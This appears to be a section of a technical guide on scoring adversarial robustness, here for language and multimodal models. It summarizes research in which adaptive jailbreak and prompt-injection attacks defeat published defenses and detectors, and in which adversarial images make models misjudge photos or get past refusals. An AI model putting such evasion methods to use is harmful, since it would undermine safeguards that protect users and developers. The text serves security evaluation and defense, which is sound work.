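| High | High | The defense may have removed many weaknesses, as adversarial training does, or every attack may have been too weak | Run an adaptive attack and larger budgets. For an ensemble, include an attack that reweights the sub-models. Add robust and same-defense surrogates |
| High | Low | Adversarial examples are easy to find with the weights, but these surrogates rarely produce them. DVERGE without adversarial training is an example | Train several same-defense surrogates from different seeds, and run query-based attacks if the threat model allows them. Work out what happens if the weights leak |
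| Low | High | The white-box attack missed examples, often because of gradient masking or poor optimization | Count the transferred examples against the white-box score image by image. Then repair the white-box attack and run it again |
| Low | Low | The defense gives little protection at this budget, and more attacks can't raise either worst-case score | Confirm that every example stays within the budget, then measure smaller budgets if the threat model includes them |

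## Scoring defenses of language and multimodal models

Language models answer in free text, and multimodal models also accept images as input. Attacks on them mostly take two forms. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, and the model carries them out. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's goals that the attack achieves. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the equivalent of robust accuracy.

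A fixed test serves as the transfer test: the evaluator reuses, unchanged, attack prompts that worked on other models. For the white-box test, the evaluator uses an adaptive attacker who knows how the defense works and keeps revising each prompt based on the target's responses.

An adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily have the model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes attackers who have full access to the model, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its text. Evaluators should therefore report which kind of access they assumed.

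### What changes when the input is text

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, find and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

Researchers usually set no perturbation budget for jailbreaks and allow any text, because a jailbreak, unlike an altered image, has no correct label to preserve. The developer wants the model to withhold weapon instructions whatever the prompt. Without a budget to raise, an evaluator can't check an attack by confirming that accuracy eventually falls to zero. It is also unclear which attacks should count. If an attacker pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but gives the attacker nothing new.

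Text is also hard to search. An attacker can move a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only swap a token (a word or piece of a word) for another token. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and mostly use language models to propose and revise prompts. Skilled people still often beat programs at attacking language models, though simple programs beat people at attacking image classifiers. People may lose this advantage, given how well the AI agents in *Claudini* invented white-box attacks. For now, a failed gradient attack is weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images.

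Outsiders have only query access to many of the most widely used models, and Rando and colleagues note that companies update them without notice. Two evaluators who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

### Twelve defenses under both tests

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

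Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Their attacks succeeded every time against StruQ, another defense based on training, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt. Data Sentinel, a detector built around a secret key, was reported to miss almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

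They tested the other seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do office and travel tasks and encounters planted instructions to do something else. The fixed attack is one template from the benchmark. The adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks the model completes, which corresponds to clean accuracy.

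| Defense | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
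| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defense. A developer who tested a useless defense on this model could have reported perfect security. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against the undefended model. An evaluator should always run the fixed attack on the undefended model first, because an attack that rarely succeeds there can't measure a defense.

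On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search succeeded against them 71% and 89% of the time, respectively. PIGuard was the most robust of the seven defenses, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it, and a detector that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks.

Nasr and colleagues say that the two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Part of the drop may be chance, since the search's results vary a lot between runs and it ran only once on each of 80 scenarios. A larger search might also close the gap.

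Giving the attacker information about the defense raised the search's success rate against MELON on a Llama model from 76% to 95%.

More than 500 people also attacked these systems in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any of up to several hundred contestants succeeded, while the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

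The study left out defenses that plan all of a model's actions before it reads any untrusted text. These defenses work only for some tasks, but planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that developers still score defenses outside the model mostly on fixed benchmarks, and that there is no standard independent adaptive test for these defenses.

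Later tests also found weaknesses under adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the fixed test used 420 cases and the adaptive test used 40 that were known to be vulnerable. In November, *MetaPI* (2026) found no defense that kept both strong security and strong performance on ordinary tasks under adaptive attack.

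### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can often score a prompt injection by checking whether the model took the forbidden action, such as sending an email. But scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether an answer is harmful. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually use another language model, called a judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 6,642 answers from four open models under attack, all of which one judge had already marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with that judge in only 1,437 cases, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

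The sample leaves out answers that the first judge labeled safe, including most plain refusals, which are probably easy to classify. The judges may therefore be much more accurate than a coin flip across all answers, but the flagged answers determine the attack success rate.

A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected measured rate as

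$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second.

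On image classifiers, apart from sampling error, a measured score could only be higher than true robust accuracy. With an imperfect judge, it can be lower as well. To correct for this, an evaluator can have people label a sample of answers, estimate both rates and solve for α:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The evaluator needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, because they vary with both. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation also depends heavily on its underlying model and the wording of its instructions.

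A judge can also inflate a defense's score. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense with an output filter similar to the judge could score almost perfectly, because the filter blocks whatever the judge would flag and both miss the same harmful answers. Automated attacks can learn to score well without achieving anything harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

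### How repeated sampling changes the score

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Counting a request as safe only if every try fails is the per-example worst case again, and the result depends heavily on K. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 forbidden requests. With the first model, every request has a 2% chance of success on each try. With the second, two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do. The expected share of requests that withstand every try is:

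| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance on every request | 98% | 82% | 36% |
| Two requests always succeed | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The two models look identical after one try, but an attacker with 50 tries gets most of what they want from the first model and almost nothing from the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that ignored the number of tries. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance overall. In their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model, they submitted each forbidden request unaltered 50 times, with highly random sampling, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of requests. The best attack in an earlier study of that model scored 88% with about 50 tries, though under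 a different judge. Papers on attacks that use many tries should therefore include plain repetition as a baseline.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 40% of requests after 50 tries. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated tries had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

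*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that papers report the number of tries inconsistently, and advises researchers to avoid comparing results from different numbers of tries or to label such comparisons clearly. When running many tries is impractical, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates the result from a few tries by modeling how the chance that a single try succeeds varies between requests. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful only if every try works. That rule measures how reliable an attack is, but it would greatly overstate a defense's safety if the attacker needs only one success.

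### Images that transfer to hidden models

Images still have a perturbation budget, so multimodal models can be given the original kind of transfer test. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran one on commercial models current in spring 2026 in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They used a standard attack on public models to make the adversarial images, mostly with a budget of 8/255, and had no access to the target models' weights.

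One test used eight photographs of well-known historical events, altered to make a model call the events fake. Each model was asked about each photograph five times.

| Model | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% |

Seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once in five tries. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 62.5% of individual tries, but it withstood all five on at most one photograph, so its per-example score was at most 12.5%. Eight photographs are too few to rank the models, and another language model judged the answers.

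The attacker's goal also affected the scores. In a test with 90 altered pictures of public figures, four models failed to name the right person 84% to 96% of the time but named the person the attacker had chosen only 22% to 54% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 weren't in this test because they refuse to identify people. In a test of content rules, an image generator refused every request to edit pictures of public figures but accepted 86% of them when the pictures were altered.

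As with classifiers, the attack worked better with a larger perturbation budget. At 4/255, the models almost never output the attacker's chosen name, and 16/255 worked much better than 8/255. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack, and some needed 32/255. Zhang and colleagues admit that their changes aren't always invisible. Their attack needed far more steps than the ten or so that suffice on ordinary classifiers. Most of the gains came in the first 10,000 steps, after which success against one model fell slightly.

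Hidden weights didn't protect these models from simple transfer attacks. Outsiders can't measure white-box accuracy on such a model, so a transfer test is one of the few ways they can show that its robustness is low, though a good result would be much weaker evidence that its robustness is high. Zhang and colleagues also note that images made to cause a jailbreak or a prompt injection transfer unreliably, while images that make a model misperceive their content transfer consistently. A low success rate for jailbreak or injection images is therefore poor evidence about misperception attacks.

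### The case for fixed attack sets

Despite these weaknesses, fixed sets are repeatable and take few resources to run. The study that ran 420 fixed cases cut its adaptive test to 40 because running every adaptive attack on all of them would have taken too many resources. Adaptive results also depend on the attacker's skill, budget and luck, so they may change from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to the model.

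Developers can therefore use a fixed set to catch regressions, the failures that an update introduces. Suppose a model withstands 480 of 500 stored prompts before an update and 440 afterwards. If the judge and the number of tries are the same, the drop is probably a real loss of protection, and the developer can read the 40 or more new failures one by one. An improved score is harder to interpret. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the old version, but attacks succeeded far more often once testers developed new ones for the upgraded model.

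Fixed prompts also represent attackers who copy what has worked elsewhere. In a contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), one attack worked on 45% to 58% of the tested behaviors for three Gemini models and on 33% for two models from other companies. More capable models weren't clearly better at resisting transferred attacks.

The hold-out rule also applies to language and multimodal models, since developers may have trained on a public set of prompts. A developer can keep some prompts private and add newly discovered attacks, while still reporting results on the old ones separately so that scores can be compared over time.

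A fixed test remains useful alongside an adaptive one, even for estimating the worst case. *AutoDojo* found a few settings, mostly with weak defenses, in which the fixed attack succeeded more often than the adaptive one. An evaluator who has run both should therefore combine them with the per-example rule.
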